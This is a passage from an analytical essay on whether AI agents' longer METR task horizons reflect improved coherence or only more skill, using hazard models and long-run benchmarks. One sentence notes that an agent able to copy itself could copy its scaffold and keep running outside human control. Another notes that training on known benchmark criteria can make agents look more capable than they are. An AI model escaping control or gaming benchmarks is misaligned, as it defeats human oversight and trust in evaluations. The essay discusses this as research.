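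Even on the database task, the improvement might come from skill. The agent may make fewer mistakes because each step has become easier, rather than because it keeps better track of its earlier choices. Only testing the steps separately, as in the measure of the coherence gap, would distinguish these explanations. The agent might also learn to convert all the records with a single script, which would reduce the 40 steps to a handful. Its success would then show mainly that it can write the script.

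METR's results do not show whether longer horizons come from better coherence or only more skill. Nguyen and Fithian estimated a single ability number for each model and found that, after rescaling, it reproduced METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), so a horizon carries about as much information as a single ability score. They also found that in 83% of sets of repeated runs, the runs either all passed or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if each run were an independent draw from the fitted curve. This would fit tasks that depend on one idea the agent either has or lacks, but an agent could also lose track at the same point every time.

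### Other explanations for the growth

Several changes in how developers build and run agents could have lengthened task horizons. A change improves coherence if it makes the agent itself better at keeping track of long work. Other changes can lengthen horizons without improving coherence, by giving the agent less to keep track of or more chances to succeed despite losing track.

**Reinforcement learning** is the most likely of these to have improved coherence. When the reward depends on the outcome of a whole run, training encourages any habit that helps, including checking work and sticking to a plan. Kwa and colleagues suggest that training models this way to take many actions in sequence could explain the faster growth since 2024, but that the gain could be a one-time one. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek on its model of that name, found that scores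 on several coding benchmarks kept rising with more of this training, whether the model trained in one scaffold or several.

But the same rewards also teach ordinary coding skills. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposes that agents fail at a constant rate as tasks get longer. He also points out that a program can score every METR task and that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Scholl argues more generally that when developers know exactly what counts as a solution to a benchmark, they can often train on those criteria until a model does reasonably well, especially if they can also measure partial progress. An agent might learn to run the tests after every change and so appear coherent wherever tests exist. Reinforcement learning would count as closing the gap if the improvement carried over to long work that no program can check.

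Larger token budgets are more of a workaround for poor coherence. They can let a model see more text at once or write more in total. DeepSeek reported that letting the model see up to a million tokens improved its results on extremely long tasks. An agent that can still see its earlier work is less likely to contradict it, so coherence is less of a problem on tasks that fit in view. On longer tasks, the agent has to choose what to keep, and the problem returns.

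Writing more seems to help agents less than it helps people. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) used Elo ratings, which rank competitors by their results against each other, to measure how the quality of agents' solutions to open-ended problems changed as they used more tokens. Agents improved quickly at first and then more slowly, until continuing a run gave worse results than spending the same tokens on fresh attempts. Human contestants in past competitions kept improving at a growing rate. An agent that built well on its earlier work should beat one that keeps starting over, so this is evidence that a gap in coherence remained. A bigger token budget can still lengthen a horizon by allowing more attempts at a hard step.

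**Better scaffolds** work around the gap most directly. A scaffold can make an agent keep notes, or summarize the early part of a run once the whole run no longer fits in the model's context window. If the summary leaves out the reason for a fix, the agent may later undo it. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows theoretically that a model able to carry out each step of a scaffold may still be unable to represent the computation that the steps perform together. A scaffold can therefore help even a model that is already skilled at every step.

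Scaffolds probably explain little of the growth in METR's original results, because METR ran most of the models in one basic scaffold that only trimmed old text in a simple way. They matter more for the agents that companies sell, but their effect is hard to isolate. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested scaffolds for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on interactive puzzles. One scaffold asked the agent to stop and report any difficulty before continuing. With it, the agent used more tokens than with the plain version in every comparison, and on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles the scaffolds with higher average scores also had higher average costs. The extra reasoning may have caused the gains, or agents that did better may have used more tokens because they reached more levels.

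Whether a workaround is good enough depends on the agent's task. A scaffold built for coding may discard what matters in a legal case or a negotiation, so a company that gives an agent a new kind of project may have to redesign the notes and summaries. Reliance on a scaffold matters less for the danger of an AI system keeping itself running outside human control, because an agent that can copy itself could probably copy its scaffold too.

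## Do agents fail because errors pile up as a task goes on?

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and the simplest explanation is that a longer task gives them more chances to make a fatal mistake. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live and machine parts last, can make this explanation precise. It uses the hazard, which is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. For agents, the stretch is measured in human time, so an agent is an hour into a task when it has done the part that takes a person an hour.

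How the hazard changes during a task is evidence about coherence. If an agent drifts, forgets its plan and builds on its own mistakes, its hazard should rise, because it has more to lose track of in the sixth hour than in the first. The hazard should fall if the agent learns from its mistakes and understands the project better as it works. If the hazard is constant, the agent is as likely to fail in one hour as in any other. Its total chance of failure still grows with task length, even though the agent gets no worse during the task.

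Researchers who fitted survival curves to METR's data first concluded that the hazard, the rate at which agents fail if they haven't failed already, was constant, and later that it fell as a task went on. A more recent analysis argues that horizon curves cannot show whether the hazard rises or falls.

### An agent's half-life

Toby Ord proposed the constant hazard in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. It gives the same kind of curve as radioactive decay:

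S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here S(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h is the 50% horizon, which is also the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. METR's logistic curve falls more slowly, and with a steepness of b = 0.8 it gives the same agent about 25% on eight-hour tasks.

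Ord reasons that a long task consists of many smaller ones, and that failing any of them means failing the whole task. If an agent has a 50% chance of finishing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't produce two days' work just by doing it twice. The smaller tasks can differ in length, as long as an hour-long piece carries the same risk as the six ten-minute pieces that make it up combined.

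The constant-hazard model fitted METR's original data roughly as well as the logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. It also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is a little under a third of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, and Ord considered the difference from the predicted ratio to be within the margin of error. He took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

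A constant hazard did not fit the human results. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would put their success rate at about 6% at 12 hours, but it was above 20%. Ord thought that people might be better at repairing failed steps, which would point to a real weakness in current agents. He also noted that the human curve combines people of different ability. Even if each person had a constant hazard, the combined curve would fall more slowly than a single decay curve, because the more capable people would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

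### A hazard that seems to fall

In a blog post, Hamilton (2026) tested whether the hazard is constant. He was motivated by Peto's paradox in biology. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, yet it does not get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals have evolved better ways to correct errors in their cells. Hamilton wanted to know whether AI models similarly suppress their errors as they grow larger and take on longer tasks.

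He fitted the Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis that allows the hazard to change:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The scale λ sets how long tasks can get before the agent usually fails, and a larger λ means a lower hazard throughout. The shape k sets how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard falls if k is below 1, rises if k is above 1, and stays constant if k is 1, which gives Ord's curve.

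Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model and for people. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The table shows how much the shape matters for agents (or people) with the same two-hour horizon.

| Curve, all with a two-hour 50% horizon | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 92% | 84% | 50% | 6% | 0.4% |
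| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 82% | 74% | 50% | 20% | 9% |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 | 73% | 66% | 50% | 31% | 22% |
| METR's logistic, b = 0.8 | 84% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 16% |

Hamilton called the result reassuring for agents that work for a long time. He concluded that models succeed by overcoming problems as they go, rather than accumulating errors and getting worse. The lower value for people suggested to him that people are still better at correcting their errors. Ord withdrew his earlier proposal in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He changed his mind because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with two adjustable numbers always fits at least as well as a curve with one.

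Even on these figures, the falling hazard does not explain why horizons have grown. Ord notes that k stayed near 0.6 as models improved, while the growth came from λ. Hamilton found no link between k and model size. Newer models therefore fail less often at every point in a task, but their hazard falls no faster than older models' does. Better coherence could have lowered the hazard at every point, so an unchanged k doesn't show that coherence hasn't improved. But it means the main evidence that agents get better during a task is about as strong for old models as for new ones.

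In Hamilton's update after METR released TH1.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had a λ similar to that of people, but people still had a lower k. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to that of people, because its 50% horizon was impressive but its 80% horizon was only average. He suggested that the data on any one model might be too noisy.

The choice of curve is also uncertain. The Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic for another seven, and the logistic did slightly better in a combined analysis. The curves are close in the middle of the range but differ at the extremes, where there is little data. Ord calculates that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's. The falling hazard doesn't depend on choosing the Weibull, though, because a logistic horizon curve with b at or below 1 also has a falling hazard.

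Hamilton himself pointed out the more serious problem that length and difficulty are almost impossible to separate in METR's data. A survival curve for patients follows the same people over time. METR records whether an agent passes each task, not when it fails during the task, and a two-hour task may differ from an eight-hour one in much more than length.

### How easy and hard tasks imitate a falling hazard

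Suppose half of all tasks at every length are easy for an agent and half are hard. The agent has a half-life of eight hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard ones, and its hazard stays constant within each task.

| Human time | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Apparent hazard per hour since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 50% | 71% | 29% |
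| 2 hours | 84% | 25% | 55% | 23% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% | 10% |

The agent is as likely to fail in the last hour of a task as in the first, but its hazard appears to drop by two thirds if you look only at the average success rate. That average falls more slowly at longer lengths because the agent has already failed nearly all the hard tasks, so almost every success at eight hours is on an easy one. Demographers see the same effect in mortality figures, where the frailest people die first and the survivors as a group seem to age more slowly than any of them does. Ord raised the possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper, warning that the hazard could be constant on every task without this being visible in the average.

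GPT-5's results suggest that tasks of similar length do differ this much. On tasks near its horizon, METR found that it passed about a third on all six runs and failed another third on all six. If it had a 50% chance on each task, it would get the same result on all six runs for only about 3% of tasks, instead of about two thirds.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a preprint by a single researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, shows how far the confusion can go. Zhao gives each task its own multiplier Z, which makes it easier or harder than other tasks of the same length. The chance of success on a task is then:

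p = exp(−Z (t/s)^k)

Here s is a fixed scale, and k is now the shape of the hazard within each task, after removing differences between tasks. Zhao proves that any k at or above b can produce exactly the same logistic horizon curve, given a suitable spread of Z. For a curve with b = 0.8, the hazard could fall within every task (k = 0.8), stay constant (k = 1) or rise steeply (k = 2). More tasks or better measurements of the curve would not distinguish these cases, because all three produce the same curve.

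The Weibull fits have the same problem. A fitted k of 0.6 means only that the hazard within tasks has a shape of at least 0.6, so the hazard could even be rising. Zhao simulated an agent with a constant hazard on tasks of varying difficulty and fitted a Weibull curve to its results, as Hamilton had done with real models. The fitted k was 0.53, which wrongly suggested that the agent's hazard fell during a task. Hamilton's figures for real models therefore do not support the reassuring conclusion that he and Ord drew from them.

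### What repeated runs add

Zhao separates the hazard within a task from the differences between tasks with pairs of runs at the same task, which share its difficulty. If the runs are independent, the chance that both succeed is p², or exp(−2Z (t/s)^k). Moving the 2 inside the bracket gives exp(−Z (2^(1/k) t/s)^k), which is the chance that one run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. This holds for every value of Z, so it also holds for the average over all tasks.

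If the hazard is constant, an agent is exactly as likely to pass a two-hour task twice as to pass a four-hour task once, because both involve four hours of the same risk. If the hazard rises as the task goes on, the last two hours of the four-hour task are riskier than the first two, so the agent is more likely to pass the two-hour task twice. If the hazard falls, the agent is more likely to pass the four-hour task once.

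For a logistic curve, the chance that two runs both succeed at the 50% horizon is 1/(1 + 2^(b/k)). The table gives the results with b = 0.8.

| Hazard within each task | One run succeeds | Two runs succeed as often as one run on a task | Both runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.8) | 50% | 2.4 times as long | 33% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 50% | 2 times as long | 36% |
| Rising (k = 2) | 50% | 1.4 times as long | 43% |

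The horizon for two consecutive successes is shorter than the ordinary horizon by the same factor. The differences between the rows are small, so the method needs many tasks and many runs.

GPT-5's split roughly illustrates how the method works on real results. The third of tasks it always passed contributes 33 percentage points to the chance that two runs both succeed. If it passes the mixed tasks about half the time, they add about 8 points, for a total of roughly 42%, which is close to the figure for a rising hazard. Zhao estimates a steeper curve for GPT-5 on the original task set, with b about 1.1, and at that value a constant hazard would give only 32%.

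But this calculation also shows that a rising hazard doesn't necessarily mean errors are piling up. The more consistently an agent passes some tasks and fails others, the higher the estimated k. If GPT-5 passed some tasks every time and failed the rest every time, both runs would succeed 50% of the time and k would be infinite. An agent that lacks the skill for certain tasks would produce that result without accumulating any errors.

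### The results on METR's runs

Zhao applied the method to the individual runs that METR has published for TH1 and TH1.1. Zhao excluded models with too few repeated tasks, which left 33 models in TH1 and 20 in TH1.1. TH1 and TH1.1 share 155 tasks, so agreement between their results is not independent confirmation.

No model showed a falling hazard. In every analysis that Zhao counts as formal evidence, the 95% interval for k included 1 or lay above it. Zhao calls this a failure to detect a falling hazard, since the intervals are wide enough that many models could still have one.

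For leading models (those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes), some evidence suggests that the hazard rises. The table counts the models whose whole interval for k lies above 1.

| Runs and tasks compared | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs launched in different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that people were timed on | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
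| Only tasks with estimated human times | Not possible | 0 of 6 |

On TH1, GPT-5's k is about 3.3 when estimated using pairs from different batches, with an interval from roughly 1.9 to 8. Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model of early 2026, appears only in TH1.1. Its k is about 1.8, with an interval from just under 1 to 3.6, so a constant hazard remains possible.

The TH1.1 result is much weaker than the first row suggests, because it disappears when Zhao separates tasks with measured human times from tasks with estimated ones. This is partly because smaller groups of tasks give wider intervals. But the median estimate of k across all models also drops, from about 1.5 with all tasks to 1.3 with measured times and 1.0 with estimated times. Part of the apparent rise may therefore come from mixing the two kinds of task, although the groups do not contain exactly the same models. Zhao suggests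 that a different mix of tasks or errors in the human times could be responsible, but has not been able to identify either as the cause.

Zhao also reports that AI assistants, mainly Claude, did much of the mathematical derivation, wrote the code and drafted the text, and that Zhao personally checked the proofs and results. The formula for two runs takes one line and is easy to verify. The analysis of METR's runs involves many more choices, so independent researchers should repeat it before anyone relies on the counts in the table.

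### What the result depends on

The method assumes that two runs at the same task are independent, given the task's difficulty. METR often launches runs together, and a server fault could affect all of them. A model that gives nearly the same output every time would also repeat its successes and failures. Either problem would make runs agree more often, and so make the hazard appear to rise. Zhao found no clear sign that runs from the same batch agreed more than runs from different batches, but in simulations the test detected a modest correlation of 0.1 only 5% to 13% of the time.

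Comparing only runs from different batches removes this problem, and the TH1 result still holds. Runs could still agree for reasons that persist across batches. To cancel the rise, the remaining correlation between runs would have to be large, about 0.57 to 0.77 for the leading TH1 models and 0.26 to 0.65 for those in TH1.1.

Zhao also assumes that, after accounting for length, difficulty varies by the same amount at every length, so eight-hour tasks vary no more than one-hour tasks do. This is doubtful for METR's suite, because its shortest tasks are single steps and many of its longest are machine-learning projects. Zhao repeated the analysis without the single-step tasks and with HCAST tasks alone, and the counts in the first row of the table did not change. But if the mix of tasks within HCAST changes with length, it could still distort the estimate in either direction.

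The estimate would be off if the number of runs per task depended on difficulty in a way that changed with task length, for example if METR had rerun the harder long tasks more often. METR often has to restart runs when its software breaks or a task needs fixing, and the published results do not show whether these restarts were related to difficulty.

Zhao's analysis assumes that the horizon curve is logistic. Nguyen and Fithian found that the curve isn't logistic for tasks of two to 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder. Leaving out tasks under eight minutes, which removes part of that range, changed Zhao's counts only slightly. But when Zhao replaced the logistic with a flexible curve, every interval included a constant hazard and gave little information. The assumption of a Weibull shape matters less, because Zhao proves that, if the other assumptions hold, an interval for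 k above 1 rules out a hazard that is constant or falling on average, whatever the hazard's exact form.

Errors in the human times probably hide a rising hazard more than they create the appearance of one. If the errors are random and unrelated to a task's true length, they make k look too small. Correcting for errors of the size METR estimates would raise the middle value of k for leading TH1.1 models from about 1.9 to 2.3. If experts instead estimate a typical length and the true lengths vary around it, the errors don't change k, and the correction would make it too large. Zhao also did not adjust for testing many models in many ways, so some intervals for k may lie above 1 by chance.

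### Compounding errors or harder tasks

Even if all these assumptions hold, a k above 1 describes a hazard within a task only if a long task is like a short one that continues, so that the first two hours of an eight-hour task are as risky as a whole two-hour task with the same Z. This cannot be tested with METR's data, because no task in them appears at two lengths.

If the assumption holds, a k above 1 means that agents become more likely to fail as they work, as they would if errors compounded. Their coherence problem would then grow with the length of the task. If the assumption fails, a k above 1 means only that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. An eight-hour task might contain one step that needs a rare insight, while four two-hour tasks contain none. An agent without the skill for that step would fail the long task in every run. Nguyen and Fithian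 found that difficulty for AI does not rise in proportion to human time even within METR's own suite, which makes this second explanation plausible.

Comparisons between models are ambiguous in the same way. Zhao's estimates of k tend to be higher for models with longer horizons. At face value, this would mean either that errors compound more in newer models or that their success depends more on which task they get. Zhao declines to interpret the pattern, because it may only reflect where METR's tasks fall on each model's curve.

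Records of individual runs offer more direct evidence that errors can persist. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace 95 failed runs by teams of agents on older benchmarks back to the original error. That error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run, and most runs contained evidence against it that no agent acted on.

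To tell whether agents fail because errors compound or because the tasks are harder, researchers would have to give agents the same task at several lengths and run each version repeatedly. They could also insert a mistake and see whether the agent recovers.

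## What do tests built to measure coherence over long runs show?

No task in METR's data appears at two lengths, but other researchers have given models the same simple work in short and long versions. If every step is equally hard, extra mistakes late in a run come from its length. In these tests, stronger models last much longer before they fail, and models that reason before answering avoid one of the main ways older models went wrong. But almost every model still does worse as the work gets longer. None of the tests covers Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra, whose horizons make up the latest part of METR's chart.

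### Adding up numbers

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of this kind in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied the plan (the order of the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so the model only had to carry out the steps.

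The first experiments used seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model and a rough measure of its size. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right nearly every time, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model that was 99% accurate on each turn would have an 86% chance. The difference of about 36 percentage points is a coherence gap, because each turn on its own was within the model's skill. Larger models completed many more turns, although no single turn required the extra size.

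Even a model with no coherence gap loses something over many turns. Suppose that it gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that it never repairs a mistake. The number of steps it can complete with probability s is then:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, the 50% horizon is 69 steps. At 99.5% it is 138 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so small gains on a short benchmark can produce exponential growth in horizons. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that such small gains don't mean progress is slowing. By the same formula, horizons can double repeatedly while the coherence gap stays at zero.

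### How one mistake leads to the next

The models did worse than the formula predicts because their accuracy on single turns fell during the run. Sinha and colleagues scored a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, so an early mistake did not make later turns count as wrong. They therefore observed a rising hazard directly, without the assumptions Zhao needed to estimate one from METR's runs.

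A model could do worse late in a long run because of the run's length or because of mistakes already in the record. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the recorded totals was wrong, then tested the model on turn 100. When the record had no mistakes, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, but this loss shrank with model size, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. Mistakes in the record made even these three less accurate, and accuracy fell further as the share of mistakes rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suspect it happens because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

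Reasoning helped where greater model size did not. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier total was wrong. This is the best evidence in these studies that a newer kind of model has removed a source of incoherence rather than just started from a higher level. But the models' reasoning did not refer to their earlier totals, so they apparently added up all the words again each time, which they could do because the full list stayed in view. An agent that has spent a day changing a database can't always recover by going back to its instructions, because its mistakes have changed the database.

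*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), a study of nine models on four artificial tasks, also found that accuracy fell within runs. On long runs, average accuracy per step was 58% in the first third and 44% in the last. This is weaker evidence of a rising hazard. Mittal writes that accuracy never recovers after an error, which suggests that the test may have compared each intermediate result with the true one. If so, a single early mistake would make all later results wrong, and accuracy would fall even if the agent were no more likely to make a new mistake.

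### Do stronger models lose less as the work gets longer?

One of Mittal's tasks keeps the difficulty of each step fixed while the agent acts on its own. The agent has to reach a target by following a chain of hidden links. It repeats the same operation at every step, inspecting one point to learn where the next one is, so it cannot plan the route in advance. The table shows the success rates of five of the nine models.

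| Model | 2 hops | 4 hops | 8 hops | 16 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

The three large open models in the lower rows succeed over more hops than the two small commercial ones, but they too mostly fail by 16 hops. Their success rates also fall too steeply for a constant hazard. If each hop carried the same risk of failure, success at 16 hops would be the square of success at eight, so Qwen2.5 72B would succeed 76% of the time, not 13%. Mittal still describes success as following a constant-hazard law, which fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

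The study supports only modest conclusions. All the rates in the table are multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from 15 runs, too few to rank the models. Two of the other models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, already failed most two-hop chains, which contradicts the abstract's claim that every model began near perfect. None of the nine models was near the frontier in 2026. Mittal also projects 42% success on eight-step benchmark tasks from an average reliability of 61% per step, but 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%.

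Sinha and colleagues tested leading models on a different version of their task, which asked for the sum of many words in a single response. They measured the longest list each model could add correctly at least 80% of the time. The limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Large models that answered without reasoning could add six at most. If the error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 9,800 additions and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540.

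That is an eighteen-fold difference between models that were all near the frontier in 2025, so some leading models had become far more reliable than others at long, simple work. A long sum is still an undemanding test of coherence, because a model can add parts of the list separately and then combine the results. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real work.

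Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) used more realistic work in *Beyond pass@1*. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them into four lengths by the estimated time a person would need. Ten open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published, attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, and 23,392 runs were completed. The table shows average scores in the simpler scaffold, with partial credit for partly completed tasks.

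| Kind of work | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | 2 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The score for software halves, while the score for documents barely changes. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to the number of actions an agent must take. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task that takes a person just as long needs 15 to 25. Here too, human time is a poor measure of how much an agent has to keep track of. But the study does not hold the difficulty of each step fixed. Its short software tasks include fixing a single function, and its longest include moving a program from one version of Python to another, so harder code could explain the drop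 in the software score.

Results also differed widely between models. The average share of tasks completed fell from 76% at the shortest length to 52% at the longest. The three strongest models (DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5) lost only 11 to 14 percentage points and still completed about 80% of the longest tasks, while the other seven lost 17 to 45. On software tasks of 30 minutes or more, Kimi K2.5 succeeded 82% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 12%.

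Models with similar success on short tasks could still decline by different amounts as tasks got longer. GLM-4.5 Air and MiniMax M2.5 both completed about 94% of the shortest tasks, but GLM completed 67% of the longest and MiniMax 83%. MiniMax may have kept better track of its work, or it may have had more of the skills that only the long tasks needed.

Khanal and colleagues' figures give little support for their claim that success falls faster than a constant error rate would predict. They assume that tasks in the 30-to-120-minute group are about four times as long as those in the shortest group, so if the error rate is constant, success should equal the short-task rate raised to the fourth power. They cite Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 22% of the longer tasks, compared with a predicted 33%. But eight of the ten models did at least as well as predicted, including DeepSeek V3 (85%, compared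 with a predicted 74%) and Llama 3.3 70B (37%, compared with 31%). This doesn't show that agents recover from their mistakes, because a mix of easy and hard tasks also makes average success fall more slowly.

Khanal and colleagues also tried to detect incoherence within a run. They recorded a "meltdown" when an agent's recent tool calls became more varied and the variety passed a threshold. DeepSeek V3 melted down in 19% of its runs on the longest tasks, while most weaker models never did. They conclude that strong models attempt more ambitious strategies, which sometimes get out of control. Another explanation is that the detector flags ordinary work. An agent passes the threshold of 1.711 bits over five calls by using at least four different tools, which it might well do while it searches, reads, edits and tests. The detector would also miss an agent that repeats the same failed command,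 because its calls have low variety.

### Long histories and lost goals

*Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on the same web tasks with different amounts of unrelated history. The researchers split each of 56 tasks into two halves, the second of which makes sense only if the agent remembers the first. For example, an agent might look for hotels near an airport and later have to find restaurants near "that airport". Between the halves, the researchers inserted 25,000 to 150,000 tokens of records from unrelated tasks.

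Chung and colleagues summarize the result as a fall in success from 40–50% to under 10%. GPT-4.1 fits that summary, falling from 44% with no inserted history to 3% with 150,000 tokens of it. But o4-mini, which reasons before it acts, fell only from 46% to 21%. Because the two models started at about the same level, o4-mini's higher success rate at the longest history reflects a smaller drop.

The failures look like losses of coherence. Across all history lengths, GPT-4.1 got stuck in a loop in 44% of runs and o4-mini in 43%, even though their instructions included a way to break out of one. Agents that failed to return to the right website usually carried on with the most recent inserted task. One agent was supposed to find a park map for a Six Flags in Mexico but kept looking for restaurants on Yelp. o4-mini returned to the right site in 59% of runs but finished the task in only 22%.

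This test measures recall more than the ability to carry out a long chain of work, since the original tasks averaged about eight steps. The inserted history also left the agent's browser on an unrelated website, so the agent had to navigate back, a step that agents without the history didn't need. All four models date from 2025 or earlier.

Coding agents behave similarly. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes a benchmark on which agents' performance fell at an increasing rate as a conversation grew longer. The agents reread files they had already processed and repeated commands that had already failed.

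Attempts to fix these problems with memory aids have had mixed results:

- Chung and colleagues had the agent summarize the relevant history before each step, which helped three of the four models modestly at the longest history.
- Mittal shortened the history that models could see and found that success fell faster with length, not more slowly.
- Khanal and colleagues gave agents a notepad. It never improved scores on tasks of 30 minutes or more, and it lowered them for six of the ten models.
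- *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) found that 42.6% of the tool calls made by a Kimi model on a web-research test were repeats. It added a separate manager, trained for the job, that often kept a list of requirements, leads, rejected answers and failed searches. With the manager, the model repeated itself less.

The difference may come from what each aid preserves. A shortened history can drop the reasons for earlier choices, and a growing notepad uses up steps and space, but a list of failed searches directly prevents an agent from repeating them.

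Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson introduced in February 2025, tests coherence over much longer runs. An agent operates a simulated vending business in runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. According to Wang and colleagues, every model in the original evaluation had runs that went off course because the agent misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, since each decision is simple. The models tested date from early 2025, when the longest horizon on METR's chart was about an hour, so the results show agents' starting point but not how well current agents perform.

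### Random and consistent failures

An agent that loses track of its work might fail differently on each attempt, while one that lacks a skill or pursues the wrong goal might fail the same way every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this contrast to study how failures change with length and model size. They usually ran each question at least 30 times and split the model's error into two parts:

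error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for a model that always picks the same wrong option and 1 for a model whose answers vary but are right on average.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, software bugs and safety questions. In every case, the random share of error rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Models spend longer on harder questions, so they also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had a larger random share of error than the shorter half, although both were about equally accurate. This comparison holds the task fixed, but it cannot show that length causes the erratic behavior,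 because a run may also become long when the model is already repeating itself without making progress.

Larger models did not reliably have a smaller random share. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, the share fell with size on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained models of several sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger models got closer to the target, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. They suggest that models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps.

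*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post, says that the paper's technical definition of "incoherent" differs from the ordinary meaning and that the paper switches misleadingly between the two. A reader commenting on the post asks how agents could be getting less coherent while METR's horizons keep growing.

The two findings are compatible because the paper measures the random share of error, not the amount of random error. Suppose a small model has a total error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is random, and a larger one has a total error of 0.10, of which 0.05 is random. The random share doubles from 25% to 50%, but the larger model makes half as much random error. The larger model would have a longer horizon and also be more "incoherent" by this measure.

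Random error also differs from losing track. A model that does not know the answer may guess differently each time, which counts as incoherence even though the model lacks only knowledge, while an agent that forgets its goal at the same point in every run counts as consistent. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another forum post, argues that the measure combines at least three mechanisms with different causes and remedies.

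By this measure, GPT-5's failures on METR's tasks near its horizon were mostly consistent. It passed some attempts and failed others on only about a third of those tasks. If it passed half of its attempts on that third, about a sixth of its total error was random.

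## Does the case hold at 80 percent success and above?

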